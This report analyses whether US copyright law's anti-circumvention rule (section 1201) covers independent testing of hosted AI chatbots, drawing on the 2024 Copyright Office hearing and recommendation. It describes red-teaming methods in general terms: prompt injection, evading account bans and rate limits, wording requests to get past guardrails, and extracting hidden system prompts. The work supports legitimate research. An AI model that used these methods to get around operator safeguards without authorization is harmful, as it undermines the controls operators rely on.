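# Whether contact between researchers and AI companies can replace a legal exemption for testing AI systems

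## The 2024 hearing where the question was put

Independent testers of AI systems, such as academics, journalists, security specialists and commercial auditors, neither built the systems they test nor run them. In the United States, some of them fear that their methods break section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2023 and 2024, a group of them asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption, a temporary rule that would lift this liability for good-faith research. At a public hearing on April 17, 2024, Morgan Reed, the president of a software trade association, suggested that a phone call or an email to the company might be enough without an exemption, but the researchers answered that it would not be.

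A researcher might, for example, want to know whether the chatbot on a company's website treats people differently by race. The researcher could give it the same job application many times, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the replies. The chatbot is a hosted system, which means users reach it over the internet while it stays on the servers of the operator, the company that runs it and controls the accounts. The researcher has no copy to examine and must do all the testing through an account.

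Operators test their own systems, but supporters of the exemption argued at the April hearing that outsiders should test them too because operators miss things (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing* transcript, 2024). Harley Geiger, founder of the Hacking Policy Council, a policy group, said that even large organizations often do not know what their systems will do, so they can hardly look for flaws they are unaware of. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who studies AI, pointed to research in which models were far more vulnerable in other languages than in English, where companies test most rigorously.

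Geiger described a hypothetical researcher on discrimination who uses prompt injection (text written to make a model disregard its instructions) and loses the account when the operator notices. The researcher then opens a second account, although the terms of service allow only one per person, using a new username, password and email address, perhaps a new credit card, and a tool that keeps changing the connection's IP address. Opponents complained of a shortage of real examples. The supporters did have a roughly similar real case, which they repeated in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum of a later meeting with the Office. An independent researcher had claimed that an image-producing model readily creates copyrighted images. The model's owner banned the researcher's account and then the accounts the researcher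 opened next. It also rewrote its terms to warn anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

### Section 1201 and the exemption process

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote the law with digital piracy in mind, but it can apply to a chatbot because copyright covers software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the report in which the Office weighed the researchers' request, gives the two definitions on which most of the dispute depends. An access control is a measure that, in its ordinary operation, requires a user to supply information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password check is the clearest example. Circumvention means avoiding, bypassing,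 removing, deactivating or impairing such a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner."

Those last words are why a phone call could matter legally. Someone who gets past a password check with the copyright owner's authority has not circumvented it under the statute. Permission and an exemption can therefore each protect a researcher from the same liability, but the copyright owner and the operator may be different companies, as when an online shop runs a chatbot on a model it licenses from another company.

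Congress worried that a flat ban would also block lawful uses of copyrighted works, including the research and criticism that the fair use doctrine protects. It wrote several permanent exemptions into the statute, including ones for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. It also created the triennial rulemaking, which grants temporary exemptions. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who directs the Copyright Office, takes written comments, holds hearings and consults a Commerce Department agency. The Register then recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts them. Each exemption covers a particular class of works, often only for a stated use or kind of user, and lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it. The first rulemaking, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

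Petitioners carry the burden of proof. They must show that the class includes copyrighted works and that their intended use of those works is likely to be noninfringing. They must also show that section 1201, and not some other obstacle, is causing their difficulty, and that the difficulty exists now or probably will within the next three years. "Mere inconveniences" do not count as difficulties. Petitioners must show that each point is "more likely than not" true, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

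Petitioners must also show that circumvention is necessary to avoid the harm they describe, so a working alternative can undermine a petition. If a researcher could have gained access by emailing the company, the Register could reasonably conclude that the ban on circumvention was hindering research very little.

Even if a petition succeeds, the Librarian can lift only liability for circumvention under section 1201. Contracts, including an operator's terms of service, and other statutes still apply.

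### The petition and the parties

The request began in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss, in *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, asked the Office to let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models (models that produce text, images and other content) "solely for the purpose of researching biases," and to let them share their findings and methods. As conditions, Weiss proposed that researchers have no malicious intent, take care with personal data, and actively engage with AI developers to address any bias they discovered. This engagement would come after the discovery, and Weiss did not make contact with developers a condition of starting work.

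The Office gave the petition its own class, Class 4, one of seven it considered in that cycle. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2023) set deadlines of December 22, 2023, for supporters, February 20, 2024, for opponents, and March 19 for supporters' replies.

Supporters used the first round to broaden the request. OpenPolicy (2023), a company that represents AI safety and security start-ups in policy debates, built on a text by the Hacking Policy Council and asked for an exemption covering all AI systems, generative or not, and a broad set of harmful or unintended outputs. HackerOne, a company that organizes outside testers for software makers, also supported the request, as did a group of academics, including Longpre, who filed as the Joint Academic Researchers. The Hacking Policy Council first called the work "alignment"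 research, then changed the term to "trustworthiness" because American and international standards bodies had already defined it. Its final text covered good-faith testing of an AI system for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs." That is roughly what trustworthiness research means here, and it includes testing for faults that are not security flaws.

Supporters modeled the proposed text closely on existing exemptions, but one phrase suits its purpose poorly. If the researcher had not acquired the computer system, the exemption would have covered circumvention on it only "with the authorization of the owner or operator." A researcher whom the operator has banned does not have that authorization, and the U.S. Copyright Office observed that a researcher who has it does not need the exemption.

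Supporters wanted a new exemption because they thought the existing one, for good-faith security research, covered only part of the field. OpenPolicy accepted that it may protect a tester whose findings concern the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or the physical safety of users. But a chatbot can mark down job applicants by race without leaking data or letting an intruder in, and it is hard to say with confidence that a study of it is security research. HackerOne (2024) warned that people might read the exemption as giving no similar protection to research that uncovers bias and discrimination. In a letter two days before the hearing, the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that the exemption "may not be sufficiently broad" for research outside security, and recommended that the Office consider how to cover research into bias and other harmful outputs.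 Steven Englund, who opposed the new exemption, said at the hearing that the current one presumably did not reach beyond security, though he took this as a sign of how broad the new request had become.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* lists three opposing filers in Class 4. One was Reed's organization, ACT | The App Association. Another was a coalition called the Joint Creators. Englund, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, spoke for it at the hearing on behalf of trade associations for the video game, film, music and news industries. DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the technology that protects DVDs and Blu-ray discs, jointly submitted the third filing. Much of the opposition concerned films, games and songs. Englund argued that an exemption for every program with some AI in it would extend to game consoles and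 streaming service logins.

No company that runs a major chatbot made a filing or sat on the panel. Reed was speaking for a trade association when he described what industry could do for researchers, and he could not permit anyone to test a particular company's model.

### The exchange of April 17, 2024

The Office held the two-hour hearing over Zoom. Early on, Reed said that a tester who does not contact the company in advance is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker," and that good security practice is to block such a person. Geiger replied that the exemption would leave companies free to block anyone, and would only protect the researcher from a section 1201 claim afterwards.

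The exchange about email arose somewhat by accident, about halfway through the hearing. Brandy Karl, a lawyer for the Office, had asked whether the word "solely" in the proposed text might deter research. In response, Longpre talked about what was already deterring it.

Longpre said his own lab at MIT had been thinking about projects to evaluate the trustworthiness of OpenAI's systems. (The transcript has "open AI systems," but he then mentioned emailing "them," which only makes sense if he meant the company.) The researchers read the terms of service and emailed the company, but nobody replied. They worried that they could be liable for doing research that broke the terms, and that their liability could grow if the company suspended their account and they opened another.

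Longpre did not tell the hearing what the email had asked, who at the company had received it or how long the lab had waited. He also did not explicitly say that the lab gave up the work, although Englund understood him that way. His account is a single anecdote, which is limited evidence of how AI companies generally treat such requests. Longpre also said that some of his co-authors had been testing Midjourney, an image generator, for unreliable behavior, and had lost their accounts and the money they had put into them. He added that more than 350 people in the field had signed an open letter describing chilling effects, meaning lawful research that people leave undone because they fear legal action or the loss of an account.

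Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, then raised a problem that writing to one company would not obviously solve. A customer hires HackerOne's testers to examine its product, and they find a fault in the underlying language model, which belongs to someone else. The testers have the customer's permission but not the model maker's. Cohen said there had been some concern about whether to report such faults at all.

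Reed told Longpre that most of his members broadly sided with the researchers on the value of the work, and that he was disappointed nobody had written back. But he pointed out that Geiger's council had Microsoft on its advisory committee, and he named a contact at Google. "Heck, you could've emailed me," he said. He worried that the Office was being asked for "an exception where a phone or an email would be possible," and he thought these were problems "we could probably solve within our industry through better communication," and faster than government could.

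Reed's claim was modest and hedged. He did not say that every company would answer or every request would succeed. The contacts he named were at Microsoft and Google, while the unanswered email had gone to OpenAI. His connection to Microsoft was through Geiger, whom he had known since both worked on Capitol Hill.

Englund then objected that if fear of breaching a company's terms was stopping projects, an exemption would not help, because the Office cannot protect anyone from liability under a contract. He had searched the open letter for any mention of circumvention or section 1201 and found none. Longpre asked to respond, but Karl moved on.

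She then asked whether the Office should wait three years before taking up AI research, since it was still studying AI and copyright more generally. Geiger and Longpre used their answers to return to Reed. Geiger said it would not be "a sufficient alternative" to ask researchers to work with every operator for every act of research. (The transcript has "active research," evidently a slip.) He added that the supporters were seeking only protection under section 1201, not immunity from terms of service.

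Longpre said that thousands of researchers were investigating general-purpose models, and that the uses that needed examining ranged from law to medicine to education, with children using the systems in and out of school. He said the companies were understaffed, with "maybe one or two people" reading applications or answering researchers' emails, but gave no source for that figure. He considered communication on that scale "virtually impossible" as an alternative to the exemption. The open letter cited fear of legal reprisal without naming statutes because it was a letter from a community, and legal liability was the signers' main concern.

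Later in the hearing, Karl asked whether industry self-regulation through voluntary agreements was enough to deal with bias in AI. Reed said self-regulation alone was not enough, and that federal agencies were already working with developers. Melinda Kern, another of the Office's lawyers, asked why company programs that give selected researchers access, or pay for reports of bias, were not reasonable alternatives. Supporters of the exemption called the programs helpful but small and selective. Reed warned against assuming that more such programs would always be better, because people of different cultures disagree about what counts as bias. Kern then asked whether any other opponent thought the programs were reasonable alternatives, and the transcript records no response. In his closing remarks, Reed offered to work with the researchers to find a solution that would spare everyone a section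 1201 proceeding every three years. Cohen said in hers that existing channels do not extend to all system providers or all good-faith researchers.

The Register recommended against the exemption that October, chiefly because she did not find that section 1201 caused the researchers' difficulties, and the Library of Congress (2024) adopted regulations based on her recommendation. A year later, HackerOne (2025) was still asking the White House science office to lead an effort to establish legal protections for this kind of research. Researchers have meanwhile had to rely on whatever the companies will grant, so Reed's suggestion matters in practice.

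Reed and his critics were partly talking about different things. Reed was responding to one lab with one unanswered email, and a friendly introduction might well have been enough for that lab. Geiger and Longpre were talking about everyone who might want to test any system. A channel between researchers and companies, whether a phone call, a published policy or a formal program, can be useful without replacing an exemption. To replace one, it would have to give the same researchers comparable protection for the same work, including researchers unknown to the company and tests for discrimination as well as for security holes. The protection would have to cover at least the section 1201 claim that the exemption would have removed, but it need not cover breaches of the terms of service, which the exemption would not have covered either. A favorable reply to the MIT email could have met this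 standard for one lab, one company and one project. It remains to be asked whether any channel, or combination of channels, can meet it for other researchers and systems.

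## Whether section 1201 forbids testing AI systems at all

Reed's email and the researchers' exemption both addressed the risk of a section 1201 claim against someone who tests an AI system without permission. In a recommendation the U.S. Copyright Office published in October 2024, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that this risk was probably slight. She found that an exemption "is not necessary to allow this socially important research" because the research did not seem to violate section 1201. If she was right, researchers don't need a company's consent to comply with section 1201, but they may still need it to keep their accounts.

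### The Register's argument

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to what the evidence covered. Supporters had asked for an exemption for programs on any device "on which an AI system operates," which could have included phones and televisions. Nearly all their evidence of problems concerned hosted generative systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. They gave no example of section 1201 hindering research on other kinds of AI, or on models researchers can download and run themselves. In a paper the academics had cited, Longpre and colleagues explained that outside testers concentrate on Meta's downloadable models because they can't lose their accounts for breaking a usage policy. Perlmutter's conclusions therefore concern hosted generative systems tested without the operator's authorization.

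She then considered which copyrighted works the researchers might be accessing. A chatbot usually consists of several programs besides the model, including the interface, the filters and the software that tracks usage. She thought copyright probably protected at least some of these. She was less sure about the model. Nobody had conclusively settled whether copyright covers generative models, and a person typing into a chatbot may never gain access to the model in the legal sense, since other programs can pass text between the two. She left these points open because the petition failed on other grounds.

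Perlmutter thought it unclear whether the researchers' conduct would amount to infringement, but found that if it did, all four fair use factors would favor them. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Supporters of the exemption argued that the researchers' studies produce new information about a system's faults, deal with functional code and copy very little of it. They added that a study makes the product more valuable when it leads the company to correct a fault.

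The petition failed on causation. Supporters had to show that they could lawfully reach the systems if section 1201 did not stand in the way, and Perlmutter thought the real obstacle was the operators' control of their own servers. An exemption would not stop an operator from closing an account, banning a credit card or refusing to sell a customer more usage. Nor would it stop an operator from changing a model halfway through a study, or from withdrawing technical data about the model's output that researchers had relied on. Perlmutter also cited the supporters' own statements. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers," and Longpre and colleagues had conceded in their paper that legal safe harbors do not stop companies from suspending accounts.

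This is good evidence that an exemption would not have been enough for many researchers, but it does not quite show that it would have been useless. Some researchers might accept losing an account but still fear a federal claim, and an exemption would help them even though the operator could still ban them. So whether researchers need an exemption depends largely on Perlmutter's further finding that their methods are probably not circumvention.

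### Accounts, rate limits and guardrails

Supporters of the exemption argued that account requirements, rate limits and guardrails were access controls. Under the statutory definitions, a measure controls access if users must supply information or go through a process to get in. A researcher circumvents it by bypassing or disabling it, not by merely breaking a rule about using the system.

Account requirements came closest to bringing the research under section 1201. Perlmutter accepted that a system which checks a password or other credential is a textbook access control, and that someone who hacked it could violate section 1201. But the supporters described researchers who open a new account after a ban, with a different credit card and phone number, or who borrow a colleague's account. These researchers give the system a valid credential instead of hacking it, and the check works as it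 should.

Most federal district courts that have considered the point agree that using a valid credential without permission is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems*, a 2004 case on which Perlmutter relied, a New York court accepted that a password check was an access control. It found no circumvention, because nobody had accused the defendant of getting in without a password the plaintiff had generated. Another court said Congress was not trying to combat the use of deception to gain access. On this reading, the researcher in Geiger's hypothetical has broken the terms of service but not section 1201. Perlmutter added that finding such conduct outside section 1201 did not mean she approved of it.

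A rate limit caps the number of requests a user may send in a given time. Perlmutter thought it failed the test because it requires users to hold back rather than to supply anything. Supporters said that one way researchers deal with rate limits is to have their software wait a little longer after each refusal. She considered this closer to compliance than to circumvention, and noted that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it, with sample code.

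Changing an IP address so that requests seem to come from different places is a harder case. Perlmutter found the evidence on it thin. She cited *Couponcabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website had blocked all traffic from certain internet and cloud providers, and the defendants had reached it through others. The court held that this kind of block did not effectively control access. That is one trial court's decision about a coupon site, so a researcher who gets around a chatbot's limits this way has weaker legal support than one who waits.

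Guardrails are measures meant to stop a system from producing harmful or otherwise unwanted output. Some are filters, which check a user's text before it reaches the model or the model's answer before it reaches the user. Others are hidden instructions that the operator adds to the user's text, or extra training that makes the model less likely to give certain answers. Researchers test guardrails by wording requests to try to get answers the operator wanted to prevent.

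Perlmutter gave two reasons why getting past an AI system's guardrails with a cleverly worded request did not seem to fall under section 1201. The first was that guardrails do not make users supply anything to gain access, and they let through an almost unlimited variety of requests. The line between permitted and forbidden requests is also blurred. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. In another, an Nvidia filtering tool blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests but also 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones. The second reason was that the system handles a cleverly worded request like any other. The researcher has not switched off or damaged the guardrail, and any penalty comes from how the operator reads its terms of service.

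The failure rates seem the weaker part of this argument, because a lock that sometimes fails may still be a lock. It matters more that a guardrail controls which answers a user gets, not whether the user gets in, as a password check does. DVD CCA and AACS LA, which opposed the exemption, similarly argued that overcoming a guardrail gives a user no more access to the underlying copyrighted work than before. So some opponents thought researchers did not need the exemption, at least for this kind of testing.

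The academics also mentioned fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on chosen examples. They cited a study that found this could weaken a model's earlier safety training, sometimes unintentionally. Perlmutter doubted that a section 1201 claim over fine-tuning would succeed, partly because a safeguard that harmless use can weaken is unlikely to count as an effective control.

All of this depends on how the systems worked in the studies she reviewed, which dated from 2023 and 2024. If an operator limited some functions to users with a special credential, that restriction would be much closer to a password check. Her reasoning about guardrails would not cover a researcher who broke through it.

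### The evidence of chilled research

Perlmutter also found too little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone. The supporters' best-documented cases were account bans by Baidu and Midjourney.

Gelei Deng and colleagues tested ways to get past the guardrails of several chatbots. They left Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main study and ran a smaller test on it instead. They did so partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions, which made long experiments "infeasible." Perlmutter accepted their experience as some evidence that account checks and rate limits hinder research. But the team had not said that it could have bypassed Baidu's measures, or that fear of section 1201 or any other law had kept it from trying.

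The Midjourney case is apparently the one that supporters described to the Office again in August 2024. The banned researcher, Reid Southen, opened two more accounts and finished the project, although Midjourney closed those accounts too and kept the subscription fees. Perlmutter read the threat of "legal action" in the company's new terms as a vague warning about infringement that was not aimed at Southen or at people who open new accounts. She found no sign that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim.

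She contrasted these two cases with five studies that had run into no apparent trouble. Deng's team reported no incidents when it tested two OpenAI models as well as Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard. The other four studies all covered OpenAI's systems, and one also covered Anthropic's and Google's.

Supporters had also claimed a general chilling effect, citing the paper by Longpre and colleagues. Perlmutter found no example in it of a project that section 1201 had deterred or ended. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that security researchers had once needed an exemption, that OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of hacking its model, and that someone had petitioned for an exemption for AI research. Perlmutter replied that the security researchers had done different work and offered different evidence, that OpenAI's accusation had no clear link to section 1201, and that the petition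 could not be used as evidence in its own support.

She did not require supporters to show a lawsuit or a threatening letter. But because she doubted that a section 1201 claim over this research would succeed, she thought it significant that they had no concrete example at all. The unanswered email from Longpre's lab at MIT would probably not have counted as one, since the lab was worried about OpenAI's terms of service.

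The completed studies are weaker evidence than they look, because they come only from researchers who went ahead. A lab that drops an idea after talking to a lawyer has no study to publish. Still, supporters of the exemption had the burden of proof, and hundreds of people signed the open letter about chilling effects. Supporters did not produce a signed statement from any researcher who had abandoned a project over section 1201, though even one would have helped their case a great deal.

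Asking for an objective reason to fear section 1201 is also slightly circular. In 2023 the Office had not said how the law applied to chatbots, so lawyers could reasonably have told a university to be careful. Perlmutter's analysis removed some of that uncertainty, but researchers were denied the exemption they had sought because of it.

Supporters read the decision in roughly the same way. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasons for the denial "actually good news" because the Office had explained that common testing methods do not by themselves violate section 1201. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.) HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* said the decision lowered researchers' legal risk but fell short of the full protection they had asked for.

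### Disagreement inside the government

Before making her recommendations, the Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. In September 2024, NTIA advised her to grant the exemption. But according to the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA agreed with her about most of the methods in question. It thought that opening a new account after a ban was not circumvention, and that a rate limit takes effect only after the user has access to the program.

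NTIA and Perlmutter disagreed about system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator adds to a user's text. Operators often train a model not to reveal these instructions. NTIA argued that a researcher who words a request to make the model disclose them has circumvented an access control. Perlmutter replied only that such requests, as the evidence described them, were unlikely to be circumvention, for the reasons she had given about guardrails in general.

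That reply does not fully answer NTIA's example. Perlmutter had complained that it was unclear what work researchers reach when they get past a guardrail, but here it is fairly clearly the system prompt, a text that the operator wrote and meant to keep hidden. Her other argument still applies, since the model processes the request like any other and nobody has disabled anything. NTIA's view also depends on treating a model's trained tendency to refuse as a measure that "effectively controls access," though it is very different from a password check. Her position looks stronger overall, but a careful lawyer would probably treat attempts to extract system prompts as riskier than a study of bias in a chatbot's ordinary answers.

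After finding one method that might violate section 1201, NTIA concluded that the law was harming research. It believed the academics who said that section 1201 chilled their work separately from the risk of suspension. It also answered the objection that terms of service would forbid the research anyway. Breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201, so a researcher might risk only the first. This is a sensible reply to the argument that the operators' control accounts for all of the harm to research. It explains how section 1201 could deter someone but doesn't identify anyone it had deterred, and Perlmutter found the academics' statements too vague to show that it had.

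NTIA would also have dropped the condition limiting the exemption to systems the researcher had lawfully acquired or had authorization to test. Perlmutter called this a "dramatic expansion" of past practice and said she would have significant reservations, partly because unauthorized testing might impose costs on operators.

As a fallback, NTIA asked Perlmutter to read the existing exemption for security research as covering at least some trustworthiness research. It suggested that a tendency to produce biased or discriminatory output might count as a "security flaw or vulnerability." Perlmutter declined. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and it was unclear whether the evidence would have supported an expansion. The security exemption also requires lawful acquisition or authorization, so a wider reading would probably not have helped people who test hosted systems without permission.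 It is still uncertain whether the exemption covers any studies of bias.

The Justice Department's computer crime section had written in support of the research before the hearing, and Senator Mark Warner sent a letter in May 2024. Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* quoted Warner's argument that the public's safety and fair treatment depend on such studies. Perlmutter mentioned the two letters only for their emphasis on the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. She had already conceded that value, and the petition failed for other reasons.

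In the same letter that discussed Class 4, NTIA (2024) described a general problem with the rulemaking that helps explain why the law had stayed so unclear. Neither side has much reason to say that section 1201 does not apply. People who want an exemption nearly always argue that their conduct would otherwise be illegal, because they want the certainty an exemption brings. Copyright owners may not want to admit that a measure falls outside section 1201, since that could narrow their own rights. NTIA asked the Office to say plainly when it was denying a request because the law did not apply, and for AI research Perlmutter largely did.

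She also thought that granting the exemption might do harm. If the Librarian exempted research that section 1201 probably does not forbid, people might infer that similar conduct outside the exemption was illegal. A journalist or artist who tested a chatbot for a purpose the exemption did not mention could then be worse off. NTIA was more concerned about researchers who avoid testing while any legal doubt remains. The two agencies mostly agreed about what the law allows, but differed over whether to grant an exemption for the small part that was uncertain.

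### What the recommendation left open

Perlmutter did not decide whether contact with companies is an adequate substitute for an exemption, although Kern had raised company programs at the hearing as a possible alternative. She had no need to decide this because she found that section 1201 was not blocking research.

Perlmutter came closest to the subject in a footnote about a comment from HackerOne. HackerOne had described cases in which the company that owns an AI system takes part in an access program or pays for reports of bias, but another company that runs the system on its own platform does neither. Perlmutter said HackerOne had offered no evidence about such cases, and she did not discuss them further. The footnote neither supports nor contradicts Reed's suggestion that a phone call could solve the problem.

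A recommendation from the Register does not bind a court. A judge may find it persuasive, but a company could still sue a researcher under section 1201 and ask the court to read the law differently. Perlmutter wrote only that the conduct "does not appear" to implicate section 1201 and that a violation was "unlikely" on the evidence she had. NTIA noted that the Office could warn people of this risk when it denies an exemption because the law seems not to apply. It added that even an exemption leaves some risk, because a copyright owner can still argue in court that the exempted use is infringing.

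An exemption would still give researchers a regulation that lifts liability for circumvention. Without it, they have to rely on a well-reasoned opinion that their testing involved no circumvention. That opinion is strong support for someone who opens a second account, but weaker support for someone who extracts a system prompt. To replace the exemption, a company's permission would have to remove the remaining uncertainty, though there may not be much of it for most ordinary testing.

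Companies have since sued under section 1201 over automated use of websites. Techdirt's *dmca 1201*, a collection of posts by writers who oppose these lawsuits, covers two of them. Google sued SerpApi, which scrapes its search results, in late 2025. By July 2026 a judge had dismissed the case but left Google free to refile. Reddit had sued SerpApi, the AI search company Perplexity, and others in the fall of 2025, alleging that they were getting Reddit's content through Google.

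Neither case is about testing an AI system, and a dismissal that allows the plaintiff to try again settles little. But Google, which also runs a major chatbot, was willing to bring a section 1201 claim over automated use of a service on its own servers. In 2024, Perlmutter found no indication that operators of hosted systems were using section 1201 to deter research. That may still be true, but a researcher who sends a chatbot thousands of automated requests now has somewhat more reason to worry than in 2024.

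### The 2026–27 rulemaking

Perlmutter stressed that the denial was not a judgment on the merits of the research. She suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to return in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. That rulemaking is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Office published a notice grouping the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments and evidence are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22.

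*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter's account of the notice, reports 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. It names six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, removing viewer-tracking software from smart televisions, two on video games, and repair. None of these is about testing AI systems. The article does not name the other four, so it leaves open whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research.

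Gayed quotes the Office as confirming in the notice that an existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit institutions bypass access controls to compile training data for AI models, within the exemption's limits. That exemption covers collecting books and films to study, so it doesn't help someone testing a chatbot. The Office also intends to renew the security research exemption in its current form, which would leave the question NTIA raised about bias research unanswered for another three years.

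Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, and any new ones would presumably start at the same time. The deadline for petitions has passed, so if none of the four unnamed classes covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it would have to wait for the following rulemaking or persuade Congress to act.

If one of the classes covers AI testing, supporters will need better evidence than they had in 2024. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a researcher gave up a particular study because of section 1201, and the planned method plausibly counts as circumvention. Supporters could start with NTIA's example of the system prompt. But they would then have to argue that the law forbids a method that the Register has said it probably allows, and a company could later quote that argument in a suit against a researcher.

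## What an exemption, a permission and an account each give a researcher

A researcher can have protection from legal claims, a chatbot operator's consent to the research, or a working account without having the other two, but the debate often treated all three as the same thing. If the Librarian of Congress had adopted the exemption in 2024, it would have removed one possible lawsuit. The operator would still have decided whom to let onto its servers, and a researcher it had banned would still have had no account.

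A researcher who opens a second account after a ban has access until the company notices, but doesn't have its consent. A researcher with a letter from the company promising not to sue has consent and some legal protection, but an automated filter may still close their account on the first day of testing. An exemption, if it applied to hosted systems, would protect a researcher even if the company had refused them both consent and an account.

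In the U.S. Copyright Office transcript, Reed asked whether supporters of the exemption wanted good-faith researchers to have a digital token that would get them past a system's normal defenses. Geiger and Longpre both said no. Reed then described the request as "post-fact liability protection," which he said "could be good, could be not."

A successful phone call might get a researcher something like a token. The company would then know who the researcher was and could let the tests through. The researchers had not asked the Copyright Office for that kind of access, and the Office could not have granted it. So Reed's phone call and the exemption overlap only in their effect on a section 1201 claim.

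### Why consent has legal force

An exemption excuses circumvention, but under the statute's definition, no circumvention takes place if the copyright owner has agreed to the test. Two researchers can therefore send a chatbot the same text and be in different legal positions because only one has an email from the owner agreeing to the test.

The same email can also protect the researcher against other claims. The main federal hacking law punishes access "without authorization," and the operator can give that authorization. It can also waive its own terms of service and keep the researcher's account open. Consent can therefore provide both legal protection and access, which no exemption from the Librarian can do.

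This is why the U.S. Copyright Office called an exemption limited to authorized testing "unnecessary." Supporters had borrowed that condition from the exemption for security research, where it makes more sense because the exemption also covers lawfully acquired devices. Someone who buys a router can take it apart without asking anyone. But nobody acquires a hosted chatbot, so only the authorization condition could apply.

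Perlmutter's point holds when the company that authorizes the test also owns the copyright, or can speak for the owner. It is weaker when a bank runs a chatbot on software it licenses from an AI company. The bank can authorize testing on its own computers without the AI company's agreement. An exemption that required only the bank's authorization would have protected the researcher from a claim by the AI company. Cohen had raised a similar problem at the hearing.

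Consent also covers only what its wording includes. A friendly reply from a company's press office may not bind the company or mention automated testing or second accounts. A permission is unlikely to help much in a dispute unless it comes from someone with the power to give it and states which methods and accounts it covers. Even then, the company can usually withdraw it for future testing. The company also cannot consent on behalf of a supplier, or of a customer whose personal data appears in the chatbot's answers.

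### Contract, hacking and fraud

Breach of contract is the most obvious liability that an exemption would leave in place. Operators' terms of service may forbid getting around safety measures or holding more than one account. The Copyright Office has distinguished such breaches from circumvention since at least 2003. In a passage from that year that NTIA quotes, the Register wrote that section 1201 does not prohibit these breaches and that a company could instead sue for breach of contract or ordinary copyright infringement. The supporters stated in their own text that a researcher who qualified for the exemption might still be liable under other laws.

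Contract damages normally compensate for a loss the company can prove, and the loss from a few hundred questions to a chatbot may be small. But the terms can require a user to pay more than that, and few researchers would want to go to court to find out how much.

The hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which carries criminal and civil penalties, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*. It covers access without authorization and access that "exceeds" authorization. For years researchers worried that breaking a website's terms could count as exceeding it.

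The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The Court held that even though his purpose was improper, he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. It warned that the government's reading would make criminals of "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens," and gave breaking a website's terms of service as an example. But the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can limit a person's authorization or whether contracts can too.

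*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to chatbot testing. Researchers planned to give false information to employment websites to see whether the sites discriminated by race or gender. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. This is encouraging for anyone who tests a chatbot with invented borrowers, though it is only one trial court's view. Neither case involved someone who returned after the operator had banned them.

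State law adds to the uncertainty because *Van Buren* interpreted a federal statute, and state courts may read their own computer crime laws differently. Fraud laws are another risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) says that effective research often requires "a degree of impersonation," and that scholars have examined the risk from fraud law less than the risks from hacking and copyright law. A tester who invents borrowers and opens a new account under another email address is doing some impersonation. Fraud laws are mostly aimed at people who lie to obtain money or property, so they don't easily apply to someone who pays for a subscription and asks for advice. A researcher who sent a lender made-up loan applications would face far more legal risk, and neither *Sandvig* nor a section 1201 exemption would help much.

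### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice revised its policy on when to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy, section *9-48.000* of the manual for federal prosecutors, directs them to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The department said this was the first time it had given such a direction.

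The department took its definition of that research from the Copyright Office's 2021 rulemaking, so the policy has the same gap as the existing section 1201 exemption. A study of whether a chatbot gives Black borrowers worse advice than white ones does not clearly qualify.

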